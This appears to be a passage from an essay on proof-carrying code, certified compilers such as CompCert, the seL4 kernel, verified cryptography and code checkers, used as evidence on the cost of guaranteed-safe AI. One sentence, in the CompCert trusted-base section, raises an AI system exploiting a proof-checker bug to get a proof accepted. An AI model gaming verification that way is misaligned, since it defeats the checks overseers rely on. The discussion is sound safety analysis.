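The prover can be expected to succeed because the compiler has already done the reasoning. The compiler removes a bounds test (the test that an array index lies within the array) only after establishing that the test is unnecessary, so the prover needs to be no better at arithmetic than the compiler. Automatic proof was easy here partly because the producer had explicit reasons for what it did. A producer that reaches good results in a way it can't restate as an argument lacks this advantage.

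Necula and Lee tested Touchstone on eight programs: three image filters, a sorting routine, a linear-programming solver, a text search, a decompression routine and a string copier. On average, the programs ran about 10% faster when compiled with Touchstone than with gcc, and about 12% slower than with DEC's compiler, cc. Both gcc and cc had all optimizations turned on and added no bounds checks.

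These averages don't isolate the effect of certification on performance, because they compare compilers of different quality. Touchstone's string copier ran slower, for instance, because the compiler lacked loop unrolling, a standard optimization unrelated to proofs. The figures show that a compiler can optimize heavily and still have its output certified.

The compiler left some bounds tests in the text search (`kmp`) and the decompression routine (`unpack`), and both ran more slowly than the C compilers' versions. Both programs look up array positions in other tables, and proving those positions valid would require an argument about the whole program, which was beyond the compiler. Three other programs avoided this problem only because Necula and Lee added one-line preconditions by hand. On average, removing the extra tests cut running time by 12% and made the proofs 12% larger.

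When a proof of memory safety is missing, a quick run-time test can take its place. The program runs somewhat slower but isn't rejected, so coverage stays high. This works because a machine can test whether an index lies within an array in an instruction or two. Most claims about the quality of a piece of work have no comparably quick test.

Coverage was also limited because Touchstone's language lacked recursive data structures (such as linked lists), function pointers, floating-point numbers and data on the stack. Of these, Necula and Lee expected only function pointers to cause difficulty. They deliberately left out pointer arithmetic and manual freeing of memory, which are unsafe in general. They could therefore choose benchmarks only from programs that needed none of these features, and among those they favoured programs where removing bounds tests would matter.

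The proofs averaged 2.5 times the size of the code, and the annotations added another 30%. Of the total time, 72% went to compiling, 22% to proving, and 3% each to generating the formula and checking the proof. Certification added a bit more than a third to the compile time, and the producer did almost all of the extra work.

Certification also saved some work, so part of what Leike calls the tax was negative. While Necula and Lee were building Touchstone, failed proofs exposed many of the compiler's bugs, and they encountered only one bug that the certifier missed because it didn't break type safety. They credit the certifier with cutting the compiler's development to three person-months.

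### Smaller proofs

A proof 2.5 times the size of a program is a nuisance if the program has to travel over a network, and researchers soon made proofs smaller. Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) report proofs 10–40% the size of the code in *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java*, with early results suggesting 5–10%. Their company, Cedilla Systems, had built a tool that turned compiled Java programs into certified machine code. The tool didn't yet handle threads or dynamic class loading (fetching parts of a program while it runs), or remove bounds tests, so some of the reduction may have come from having less to prove.

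A more radical change was to stop sending the proof. Necula (2001), in *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software*, observed that proofs of type safety are long but mathematically shallow, because most steps leave little choice about what to do next. The consumer can therefore run a simple theorem prover and needs help only where several rules might apply. The producer sends a string of bits, called an oracle, that settles those choices. Choosing between two rules takes one bit, and a step where only one rule could apply takes none. A wrong bit can make the prover fail, and the consumer then rejects the code, but it can't make the prover accept unsafe code.

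The oracles were about 15% of the size of the machine code and less than a tenth the size of the corresponding proofs, and the method handled Java programs of up to 100,000 lines. Chen points out in *Efficient Type Representation in TAL* that the measurements for this line of work don't count type information or class descriptions, which the checker also needs. The consumer also has to trust a small prover, which is more complicated than a plain proof checker.

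### Types in place of proofs

*Typed assembly language* needs no separate proof. The producer attaches types to the places in the code that a jump can reach, and the checker infers the remaining types. In *TALx86*, Morrisett, Crary and colleagues built such a language for Intel's 32-bit processors and a compiler for Popcorn, a safe C-like language.

One example of typed assembly language is a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, with a counter in the register eax and the running total in ebx. The label at the top of the loop body carries the annotation {eax: B4, ebx: B4}, which means that the program may jump there only when both registers hold four-byte integers. The checker assumes these types at the label and goes through the instructions one by one, recording how each changes the types. It allows an instruction to add 1 to an integer but not to a pointer. At each jump, it compares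 the current types with those on the destination label. Return addresses also have types. If ebp holds the return address, the annotation ebp: {eax: B4} requires the function to have an integer in eax when it returns.

The annotation on the label serves as a loop invariant, restricted to facts about types. The checker needs no proof because its rules determine every step. The guarantee is as narrow as before. Morrisett and colleagues note that their function would pass the checker even without the instruction that copies the total into the result register, but would then return the leftover counter.

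This simplicity makes the checker incomplete, so it rejects some safe programs. Suppose a program sets aside memory for a pair of numbers, copies the pointer to it, writes 3 through the original pointer, and then reads the same place through the copy. The read is safe, but the checker doesn't track that the two pointers lead to the same place. It treats the memory as still empty when read through the copy, so it rejects the program. Morrisett and colleagues could have made the checker more sophisticated, but they preferred to keep the type system simple.

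A bigger limitation was that TALx86 combined an array access and its bounds test into a single unit, so an optimizer couldn't remove the test the way Touchstone did. Morrisett and colleagues were working on separating the two. TALx86 also didn't support floating-point instructions yet, and users had to trust the garbage collector (which reclaims unused memory) and a small library of unchecked support code.

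### Bartok: the same compiler with and without types

The clearest measurement of the overhead of certification itself came from Microsoft, using Bartok, an optimizing compiler for C# and related languages. Chen reports that Bartok had about 200,000 lines of code, roughly ten times as many as earlier published certifying compilers, and more than 40 optimizations, and that about 30 developers used it daily. *Type-Preserving Compilation for Large-Scale Optimizing Object-Oriented Compilers* (Condit, Chen and colleagues, 2008) describes a version modified to carry types all the way down to assembly language and compares it with the original. The typed code ran only 2.3% slower, but the compiler itself was 82.8% slower.

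Because both versions came from the same compiler, the 2.3% figure is a much better estimate of how much certification slows programs than Touchstone's results against gcc and cc. If a program's value fell in proportion to its speed, p in the earlier accounting would be about 0.98. The longer compile time would turn a ten-minute build into one of more than eighteen minutes, which would burden a developer who rebuilds many times a day but would not affect the people who run the finished program.

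Chen measured checking at about 2% of compile time, so it can't account for most of the extra compile time. Chen also reduced the size of the type information, which began at 230% of the size of the code and data, even after the compiler had merged repeated parts. A shorter notation for function types cut it to 101%, several smaller savings cut it to 64%, and storing most integers in one or two bytes instead of four cut it to 36%. TALx86's type information was about 50% of the size of the compiled code.

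Nearly all speed measurements of certifying compilers, including these, come from the compilers' own developers. These figures also cover only the programs' own code. Bartok's output still linked to libraries that the certifying compiler hadn't compiled, and the linker, which joins the pieces into a finished program, discarded the type information. A consumer who received the finished program would have had nothing to check.

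Compiler writers also have to do a lot of work to keep types correct through dozens of optimizations. For example, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2003), in *A Provably Sound TAL for Back-end Optimization*, adapted an existing compiler that had no support for their types. One of its optimizations changed 3 + d to d + 3, an equivalent form that suits the processor better. The type annotation still described the old order, so the checker would have rejected correct code.

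Tate, Chen and Hawblitzel (2010), in *Inferable Object-Oriented Typed Assembly Language*, found a way to avoid most of this work. Their system, iTalX, lets the compiler optimize freely and reconstructs the types from the finished assembly code. The compiler only has to preserve basic facts, such as the types of methods and the layout of objects, most of which ordinary compilers already have. Tate and colleagues had to change only 2.5% of Bartok's code. Inference took about 8% of compile time, and the annotations shrank to 17% of the size of the code and data.

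The prototype found complete types for 98% of the functions in a set of realistic C# programs. A strict rule would exclude the remaining 2% until someone rewrote them or extended the type system, and a single such function would make the whole program fail. Tate and colleagues proved that their method finds a typing whenever one exists in iTalX, but a type system can still be unable to express some safe code, as the two-pointer example shows.

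### Shrinking the trusted base

In all of these systems, the consumer has to trust more than a short proof checker. In Necula's Java system, SpecialJ, the procedure that turns code into a formula is a C program of about 23,000 lines, according to Chen and colleagues, and a bug in it could let unsafe code through. The proof rules could also contain errors, and Necula says the Java policy has about 150 of them. Typed assembly languages had the same weakness, because researchers had mostly proved their type systems sound by hand, and for simplified versions of what they had built.

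*Foundational proof-carrying code*, a project led by Andrew Appel at Princeton University, tried to remove as much of this as possible. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) compares how much code a user has to trust in different systems. Java virtual machines had 50,000 to 200,000 lines of such code, SpecialJ had 36,000, and the foundational system had fewer than 2,700. The paper also cites a finding that early browsers with Java support averaged one security bug per 3,000 lines. If that rate carried over, SpecialJ would have about 12 such bugs and the foundational system about one.

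The Princeton group dropped the procedure that generates formulas and defined safety directly in terms of the machine. The machine's state is the contents of its registers and memory. The definition describes how each permitted instruction changes the state, and it gives no next state for an illegal instruction or a forbidden memory access. A program is safe if, wherever it is loaded in memory, every state it can reach has a next state. The producer has to prove this from the axioms of logic and arithmetic and the description of the processor.

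Writing such a proof from scratch for every program would be infeasible, so the group kept typed assembly language but set out to prove each typing rule as a theorem about the machine instead of trusting it. The consumer checks that proof once and can then use the rules on any number of programs. In the formula F/n + m from the discussion of guaranteed safe AI, the proof of the rules is part of F, the work shared across n systems.

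F turned out to be large. In 2003 the soundness proof was over 98,000 lines long and still unfinished. *Interfacing Compilers, Proof Checkers, and Proofs for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Wu, 2005) presents the first foundational system to run from end to end and describes its soundness proof as "nearly complete". When the group added certain recursive types and record fields that a program can change, some of their earlier assumptions no longer held, and they had to rewrite parts of the proof. They expected later additions to go more smoothly.

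The compiler was also far less complete than Bartok. It handled most of the core of ML, a functional programming language, but not exceptions, arrays or strings, and it didn't reclaim unused memory. Chen and colleagues tested it on two small programs against an established ML compiler. The certified code took 1.04 and 1.56 times as long to run, and compiling took about three and six times as long. They attributed the slower code mainly to missing optimizations. One was filling branch-delay slots, which means putting a useful instruction in the position after a jump. Their typed language couldn't yet describe code optimized this way, so certification caused at least a little of the slowdown.

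Necula describes the choice between the designs as a trade-off between the consumer and the producer. The foundational approach makes the checker as small and trustworthy as possible but puts almost all the burden on the producer. Necula's own design requires the consumer to trust more, and in return it worked on much larger programs.

Even the minimal system did not shrink the specification much. Of the roughly 2,700 trusted lines, 1,865 define the logic, the processor's behaviour and safety. The theorem is that the program never executes an illegal instruction and never accesses memory outside a given range. Appel and colleagues consider the most important practical question to be whether this theorem means what users need it to mean.

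## Certified compilers and other software proved correct

Touchstone and its successors produce a separate justification for each program they compile. A *certified compiler* instead comes with a single proof that whatever it outputs behaves as the source program prescribes. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues built at Inria, the French national computer science institute. CompCert's users receive no certificates and run no checker, and they get a broader guarantee than Touchstone's. Touchstone's checker would have accepted the summing function even if the compiler had turned its plus sign into a minus. CompCert's theorem rules out any such change by the compiler, but it doesn't cover mistakes in the source program, such as a minus sign the programmer typed by accident.

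### What the theorem says

The theorem concerns observable behaviour: whether a program finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", and what inputs and outputs it performs on the way. A program goes wrong when it does something that C leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero. Let S ⇓ B mean that program S has behaviour B. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), states the property as follows:

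If the compiler successfully translates a source program S into compiled code C, and S executes with observable behavior B without going wrong, then C also executes with behavior B.

Under the theorem, if the compiler turns source program S into assembly code C without reporting an error, then C does what S does. The theorem does not restrict when the compiler may report an error, and Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. The proof therefore establishes soundness, and he leaves completeness to ordinary testing.

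The theorem also doesn't cover programs that go wrong. *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that creates an array of two numbers and then writes to a third position. The compiled program might finish normally, or it might overwrite its return address and jump somewhere unpredictable. The compiler might also remove the write because nothing uses the array. Ruling out such behavior requires showing separately that the source program never goes wrong.

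### How the proof works

The 2009 version translated a program in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages, each slightly closer to machine code. Leroy gave every language a formal semantics, which defines a program's possible states and how each instruction changes them. He then proved each pass correct separately.

Register allocation shows how such a proof goes. The program entering this pass can use any number of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few dozen registers. The pass assigns each temporary r a place φ(r), which is either a register or a slot in memory. To prove the pass correct, Leroy defines when a state of the old program matches a state of the new one. It is enough to require that r and φ(r) have the same value whenever r is *live*, meaning that the program may still read its current value. If this were required of every temporary, two temporaries could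 hardly ever share a register, and the purpose of the pass is to let them share.

Leroy then shows, for each kind of instruction, that if the two programs are in matching states and the old one takes a step, the new one can take a step with the same inputs and outputs, after which their states match again. Since the programs also start in matching states, they behave alike for as long as they run. These proofs can be chained, so proving all 14 passes correct proves the compiler correct.

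CompCert uses an unproved program for the hardest part of register allocation, choosing φ, and passes the answer to a small checker that Leroy proved correct. Two temporaries that are live at the same time need different places, and finding a good assignment amounts to colouring a large graph. The usual method for doing this is hard to prove correct. The checker tests whether any conflicting temporaries share a place and whether each value is in the right type of register. If the test fails, compilation stops. A bug in the colouring program can therefore stop a compilation or slow the compiled code down, but it can't make that code wrong.

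Checking a compiler's output against its input after each run is called *translation validation*. The validator needs its own proof that it accepts compiled code only when that code behaves like the source program. With that proof, the validator and an untrusted compiler together give the same guarantee as a certified compiler. Leroy recommends this approach whenever the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler code whose output it checks.

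Later additions to CompCert rely heavily on proved checkers that verify the output of unproved code. Monniaux and Six (2021), in *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*, added a pass that copies the first round of a loop and places it in front of the loop. Unproved code makes the copy and supplies a map from each instruction in the new program to its original. A proved checker uses the map to confirm that each copy matches its original and leads to copies of the right successors. The map is a certificate that the compiler produces and checks internally, so the user never sees it. Bonneau, Boulmé and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler*, treat instruction scheduling, the reordering of instructions to avoid delays, in the same way. The scheduler needs no proof, because a proved checker works out symbolically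 what the original and reordered code compute and compares the results.

### What stays outside the proof

In 2009 Leroy listed what the compiler's users still had to trust. The list included the parser, assembler and linker, which he had not proved correct, and the tools that turn the compiler's source code into an executable. It also included Coq (now called Rocq), the proof assistant that checks the proofs. Leroy thought the most delicate item was the formal semantics of C and of the processor's assembly language, because no proof can show that these semantics agree with the C standard and with what programmers expect.

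The list has since shrunk. The developers added a proved parser in 2014 and a proved type checker in 2015. For the last steps, Leroy and colleagues describe Valex, a tool that compares the finished executable with the assembly code CompCert generated. Valex has not been proved correct, so it adds confidence without extending the theorem to those steps.

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined what must still be trusted in CompCert. They cite a finding that Coq has had about one critical bug a year. One such bug let users prove a falsehood by defining a data type with more than 255 variants. They consider it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers accidentally exploited such a bug in a way that also escaped code inspection and testing. That argument is reasonable for well-meaning researchers, but it would be much weaker for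 a proof written by an AI system under pressure to get it accepted.

The best evidence of what the proof achieves comes from attempts to find bugs in compilers. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs with no undefined behaviour. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

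CompCert was among them, but its errors were in parts that the proof didn't cover. In one case the formal description of the PowerPC processor left out the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert produced an impossible instruction, which the assembler then rejected. The optimization passes, where the other compilers had many bugs, had none that Yang and colleagues could find. A passage from the study that AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* reproduces puts the effort at about six CPU-years. (AbsInt is the German company that sells CompCert.)

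A proof that a compiler is correct is worth more to makers of critical software than to other programmers. Leroy (2014) says in *Compiler verification* that programmers of non-critical software rarely run into compiler bugs, which are negligible compared with the bugs in their own programs. Makers of critical software have to guard against compiler bugs with extra tests and manual reviews of the compiled code.

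### Effort and speed

The 2009 version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compiler made up 14% of those lines, the definitions of the languages 10% and the proof 76%, or more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. By 2016, Leroy and colleagues put the totals at 100,000 lines and six person-years. The ratio varies between passes. Monniaux and Six report that the pass that replaces a function call with the function's body has about 560 lines of code and 2,100 lines of proof. The idea is simple enough that most textbooks would skip the correctness argument.

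Leroy and colleagues measured speed against GCC, the standard free C compiler, whose optimization levels run from -O0 (none) to -O3 (aggressive).

| Baseline | 2009, PowerPC | 2016, PowerPC and ARM |
|---|---|---|
| GCC -O0 | More than twice as fast | At least twice as fast |
| GCC -O1 | 7% slower | 10% slower |
| GCC -O2 | 12% slower | 15% slower |
| GCC -O3 | Not reported | 20% slower |

Both rounds used small test suites that the developers had assembled themselves. On 32-bit Intel processors in 2016, CompCert's code ran about 20% slower than even GCC's -O1 code.

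Later measurements by Monniaux and Six show that an average can hide large differences between programs. They added to CompCert an optimization that moves repeated calculations out of loops, then compared the improved compiler with GCC at -O2 on a set of small numerical routines and five larger applications.

| Processor | Average extra cycles | Best program | Worst program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARM Cortex-A53 | 10% | −23% | +87% |
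| RISC-V Rocket | 29% | 0% | +184% |
| Intel Xeon | 21% | −3% | +189% |
| Kalray KV3 | 8% | −13% | +88% |

On the Xeon, the worst program took nearly three times as many cycles with CompCert as with GCC. Of the five applications on the Cortex-A53, a linear-programming solver ran at the same speed with both compilers, and the other four took roughly 20–40% more cycles with CompCert.

Code compiled by CompCert is slower because CompCert lacks optimizations that GCC has, and it lacks some of them because each needs a proof or a proved checker. The proof itself doesn't slow the code, since deleting it would leave the compiled code unchanged. By the averages Monniaux and Six report, code from their version of CompCert took about 20–50% more cycles than code from GCC before they added the new optimization. Their main pass needed 2,700 lines, plus 1,500 for a supporting library, while a more general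 set of optimizations that other researchers had built for CompCert needed about 53,000.

CompCert's specification prevents at least one optimization that the C standard sometimes allows. Many processors can compute a × b + c as a single operation that rounds once instead of twice, which may change the result slightly. CompCert can't make this substitution because its theorem doesn't allow it to replace one well-defined value with another. Monniaux and Six turned the optimization off in GCC to make the comparison fair, so their figures leave out any speed it would have added.

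### Why Airbus found a gain

The percentages above, except those against -O0, apply to users who would otherwise be free to optimize. Makers of flight-control software usually weren't, because aviation rules require them to show that the compiled code matches the source code, and the simplest way to do that was to switch optimization off.

*Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* (Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, 2011) describes how this worked at Airbus. Engineers draw the control laws as diagrams of standard blocks, such as sums, filters and delays, and a code generator turns each block into a fixed piece of C. Without optimization, the compiler translates each block into one of a few known patterns of machine code. Airbus could therefore test each pattern thoroughly and confirm that the finished program contained nothing else. An optimizing compiler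 would mix the code of neighbouring blocks, so the patterns would no longer appear.

This caused a lot of unnecessary work. A block that added two numbers had to fetch both from memory, add them and store the result, even if the next block needed the result immediately. CompCert could often keep all three numbers in registers, which left only the addition.

Bedin França and colleagues compiled about 2,500 files from a realistic prototype. They compared worst-case execution times, which are upper limits that an analysis tool calculates, because flight-control software must always meet its deadlines.

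| Compiler | Worst-case time | Code size |
|---|---|---|
| Existing compiler, optimization off | Baseline | Baseline |
| Existing compiler, optimized except for register allocation | −0.5% | +0.8% |
| CompCert | −12.0% | −25.7% |
| Existing compiler, fully optimized | −18.4% | −38.2% |

The same CompCert code is 12% faster than the code Airbus was allowed to use and about 8% slower than the fully optimized code (0.880 / 0.816 ≈ 1.08). Whether the proof makes the code faster or slower therefore depends on what code the rules would permit without it. In the earlier accounting, p can exceed 1 if work without a justification has to meet a restriction that a proof would lift.

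A second study, *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, 2012), used about 3,600 files, equivalent to a whole flight-control program. The worst-case time per task fell by 10.6% on average and code size by 13.8%. The slowest modules improved by only 3.8%, largely because many of them spend their time waiting for hardware.

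The engine maker MTU found a larger gain in software that controls emergency diesel generators at nuclear power plants. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) report in *CompCert* that processor load fell by about 28% and worst-case stack memory use by about 40%, again compared with a conventional compiler with optimization switched off. Part of the gain came from a shorter way of addressing memory that MTU hadn't used with the old compiler.

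MTU had to change the C code in only one place to suit CompCert. But CompCert didn't accept the directive MTU had used to mark interrupt handlers, so the engineers rewrote that mechanism by hand in assembly language, which the proof doesn't cover. This is a small, well-documented case of work moving into unverified code because the proved tool couldn't handle it.

### Eighteen years from release to credit

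According to the project's website, CompCert had its first public release in March 2008. In March 2026, the site announced that the compiler had passed qualification for a flight computer on the ATR 42 and 72 regional turboprops. For the first time, makers of critical avionics software could claim credit under the aviation standard DO-178C for their choice of compiler. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains that this credit lets them replace certain required tests of the compiled code with verification of the source code.

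Proving the compiler correct accounts for little of that time. Most of the core proof existed by 2009, and all the work up to 2016 had taken six person-years. Some of the remaining time went into making CompCert usable. It couldn't handle 64-bit integers until 2013, and it lacked full debugging information for PowerPC, the processor family that Airbus and MTU used, until the end of 2015. CompCert also needed a company to sell and support it, and AbsInt took on that role in 2014.

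Much of the remaining work was demanding paperwork. Bedin França and colleagues explain that qualifying a compiler takes planning, documentation and verification comparable to those for the flight-control software itself. In 2012 they were still discussing how to interpret the aviation standard for a tool like CompCert. AbsInt later carried out the qualification with guidance from Airbus, and the project's website describes it as "a huge effort".

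In MTU's approach, Kästner and colleagues used the proof for the main part of the compiler, a test suite for the preprocessor (which prepares the source files) and Valex for assembling and linking. They also used the analysis tool Astrée to show that the source code never goes wrong, which the theorem assumes. MTU then had to qualify Astrée and Valex too. AI that wrote proofs faster would have shortened little of this work.

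### The seL4 kernel

The operating-system kernel seL4 was harder to prove correct than CompCert. Its proof took half a person-day per line of code, while CompCert's three person-years in 2009 work out to about a ninth of a person-day per line of compiler, including the time spent writing it. The comparison slightly favors CompCert because Coq code is more compact than C. But a compiler is also easier to verify, since each pass takes in one program and puts out another. Every part of a kernel can change memory that other parts rely on, so the proof for each part has to show that it doesn't violate the other parts' assumptions.

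Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about two person-years, and proving it correct took 20. About nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of this particular kernel. They estimate that proving a second kernel of the same type would take six.

They also report that seL4 is about as fast as other kernels in the L4 family, which is known for speed. The proof adds no run-time checks, and the team designed the kernel to be both fast and provable. They wrote it in a restricted subset of C and limited the points at which interrupts can preempt the kernel. A team that had to prove an existing kernel correct could not have made those design choices.

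The original seL4 proof covered the C code and assumed that the compiler was correct. CompCert was the obvious way to remove that assumption, but Monniaux and Six note that when developers adapted seL4 to it, the resulting code was too slow. In *Translation validation for a verified OS kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) kept GCC, which was faster but unproved, and checked its output. Their tool proved that the machine code matched the C code for all the functions in the original proof at -O1, and for most of them at -O2. Monniaux and Six observe that nobody had applied the method to other programs by 2021, which suggests it needs a lot of adjustment for each one.

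### Cryptography in browsers

Cryptographic code is the clearest case of proved software that gives up little or no speed. When a browser opens a secure connection, it agrees on a key with the server, often by doing arithmetic with 255-bit numbers modulo the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Processors work with 64 bits at a time, so a common method splits each number into five parts of 51 bits. The 13 spare bits in each 64-bit word let the program run faster by postponing carries from one part to the next, but if a part exceeds 64 bits, the answer is wrong.

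A proof can settle whether that ever happens. When two such numbers a and b are multiplied, the lowest part of the result is

a₀b₀ + 19(a₁b₄ + a₂b₃ + a₃b₂ + a₄b₁)

Each product is below 2¹⁰², and the sum contains the equivalent of 1 + 19 × 4 = 77 of them, so it stays below 2¹⁰⁹ and fits easily in the 128 bits the processor uses to hold it. Human programmers have to work out such bounds for every step of every routine, and mistakes with carries have repeatedly been found in widely used libraries. A mistake may affect so few inputs that random tests never hit one.

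Two projects brought proved versions of such code into browsers. HACL* is a library written in F*, a language for writing proved programs, and translated into C. Its developers prove that the code computes the right function, that it stays within its memory, and that secret values never determine which instructions it runs or which addresses it reads, since timing differences could reveal those values. Mozilla put the HACL* version of this key-agreement routine into Firefox in 2017 and found it faster than the code it replaced. Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), who introduced the library, report that it was usually as fast as the best code written purely in C, but between 1.1 and 5.7 times slower than the fastest hand-tuned assembly code.

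Fiat-Crypto goes further and generates the code. In *Simple High-Level Code for Cryptographic Arithmetic*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2019) wrote general methods for arithmetic modulo a prime and proved them correct once. Their system specializes these methods for a given prime and processor, with a proof that the result is correct. They applied the system to 80 primes and report that it produces the fastest known C code. Google adopted the generated code in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library that Chrome uses.

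Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues (2023) then closed much of the gap to assembly code with CryptOpt. The tool makes random changes to an assembly program, measures its speed on a real processor and keeps the changes that make it faster, whatever the reason. A proved checker confirms that the final program still computes the same function, so nobody has to trust the search. CryptOpt produced the fastest known code for the 2²⁵⁵ − 19 arithmetic on recent Intel processors.

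Cryptographic arithmetic is better suited to proof than most software. Its specification is a line of mathematics that stays the same for decades. The routines are short and use simple data, so proofs about them are comparatively easy to automate. Billions of connections run the same few routines, so the effort of proving them is small relative to their use. Unproved code also took a lot of work to write, because experts had been tuning it by hand for each prime and processor. A proof made it safe to automate that work.

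## Code checkers in everyday use: Java, WebAssembly and Linux eBPF

The proved routines in Firefox and Chrome are a tiny part of the code those browsers run. Web pages send them far more code, written by strangers, that nobody has proved correct. Browsers, Java systems and the Linux kernel use a weaker form of the idea behind proof-carrying code. Before they run a program, they automatically check that it stays within fixed limits, such as the memory it may touch. These checks reduce speed, and they limit expressiveness because they reject some safe programs as written.

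### Java's stack maps

Java programs are distributed as *bytecode*, instructions for an imaginary processor that every Java system imitates. This processor keeps intermediate results on a stack and variables in numbered slots. Malicious bytecode could store an integer and then use it as a memory address, so before the code runs, a verifier works out the type of every value on the stack and in the slots at each instruction.

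Jumps make bytecode harder to verify. *Verified lightweight bytecode verification* (Klein and Nipkow, 2001) gives a five-instruction example in which slot 0 initially holds an object of class B and slot 1 an integer. The program puts the object on the stack, stores it in slot 1, loads the object from slot 0 again, reads a field that contains an object of the more general class A, and jumps back to the store. Slot 1 holds an integer when execution first reaches the store, and an object every time after that. A verifier working alone starts with the types from the first visit and finds at the jump that they were too narrow. It then widens them to "an A on the stack, slot 1 unusable" and goes through the code again, until nothing changes.

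Eva and Kristoffer Rose proposed shipping the final description with the code. The checker then needs only one pass to confirm that both ways of reaching the store fit the description, and it rejects the program if the description is false. As in typed assembly language, only the places that a jump can reach need descriptions. Klein and Nipkow proved a version of this scheme sound and complete, and call it an instance of proof-carrying code in which the type annotation is the proof.

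The annotations save more memory than time. In *Bytecode verification on Java smart cards* (2002), Leroy, CompCert's author, calculated the memory needed on the chips in bank and phone cards. The ordinary verifier stores a description for every place a jump can reach. Each description takes three bytes for each stack entry and each slot, plus three more. A method with 5 stack entries, 15 slots and 50 such places needs (15 + 45 + 3) × 50 = 3,150 bytes (the article prints 3,450), but a typical card in 2001 had one or two kilobytes of working memory. Annotations shipped with the code can be stored in the card's slower permanent memory because the checker never changes them. However, in seven test packages they took up 50% as much space as the code on average, and 105% in the worst case. Leroy found it difficult to get them below 20% of the code's size.

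His own verifier used no annotations but required code to follow two extra rules: the stack is empty at every jump, and each slot keeps one type throughout a method. A tool outside the card rewrites correct programs to fit these rules, and nobody has to trust the tool, because the card checks the result. Over eight packages, the rewriting shrank the code by 0.1% overall, and the largest increase for any package was 2.3%. The check used about 100 bytes of working memory and took roughly a second per kilobyte of code. Making the program easier to check added much less overhead than attaching evidence to it.

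Mainstream Java adopted the annotations anyway, since desktop computers have space for them. Sun, the company behind Java, first used them in its edition for small devices. Java 6 added them to the standard file format in 2006 as "stack maps", with the old method as a fallback, and Java 7 made them compulsory for files in its new format in 2011. The Java compiler writes them automatically, so most Java programmers have probably never seen one. Developers of tools that alter bytecode did notice the change, because their tools now had to produce correct stack maps too.

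### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact code format that the major browsers have run since 2017, mostly for programs compiled from languages such as C, C++ and Rust. Its designers built the evidence needed for type checking into the format. Code can jump only out of a block that encloses it or back to the start of an enclosing loop. Each block declares the types it takes from the stack and leaves there, and each local variable has one type throughout its function, as in Leroy's second rule. A browser can therefore check the types in one pass without separate stack maps.

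This check, called validation, doesn't establish that array accesses stay inside their arrays. While the program runs, a *sandbox* only keeps its memory accesses inside one block. The browser does this either by testing each access or by reserving so much address space that no 32-bit address can reach anything else. A C program with a buffer overflow can still corrupt its own data inside the sandbox.

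WebAssembly's designers first measured its speed in 2017 with PolyBenchC, a set of small numerical routines. Seven of the routines ran within 10% of the speed of native code (code compiled directly for the processor). In *Not So Fast* (2019), Abhinav Jangda and colleagues repeated the test and counted thirteen. But small numerical routines understate how much WebAssembly slows larger programs. Jangda and colleagues also built a system to run the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of much larger real applications, inside a browser. These applications ran on average 45% slower than native code in Firefox and 55% slower in Chrome. The worst took 2.08 times as long in Firefox and 2.5 times as long in Chrome.

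Only some of that slowdown comes from checking. Browsers compile WebAssembly while the user waits, so they optimize less than an ordinary compiler does. Other causes are more closely related to the safety design, including checks for stack overflow and on indirect function calls, and processor registers that the browser reserves. Later work suggests that the sandbox's share of the slowdown can be reduced considerably. Shravan Narayan and colleagues reported in 2025 that their technique Segue, which uses an old addressing feature of Intel-compatible processors, removed 44.7% of WebAssembly's overhead on part of an older SPEC suite and 75% of it for font rendering in Firefox.

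### How Linux checks eBPF programs

Linux's eBPF lets administrators load small programs into a running kernel for networking, security and monitoring. It descends from the BSD Packet Filter, which was slower than Necula and Lee's certified filters in 1996. A compiler turns C or Rust into eBPF bytecode, and the kernel's verifier explores the paths through it before the program may run. The program must use only permitted memory, release any locks it takes, fit in a small stack and finish. Because the program comes with no certificate, the verifier has to establish these properties itself, mainly by tracking the range of values each register could hold.

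*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer, one after the other. The first takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position u and may use at most the remaining 800 − u bytes, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest. The verifier stores a range of 0 to 800 for both the start and the length of the second record, but it does not store the connection between them. It therefore calculates that the second record could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

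Tracking such connections would let the checker accept this program, but no improvement can make it accept every safe one. A program that runs a long computation and then reads memory it doesn't own is safe exactly when the computation never finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all computations. A checker that always gives an answer and never accepts an unsafe program therefore has to reject some safe ones. Sun and Su frame their eBPF work in *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof* around this conflict between soundness, completeness and decidability.

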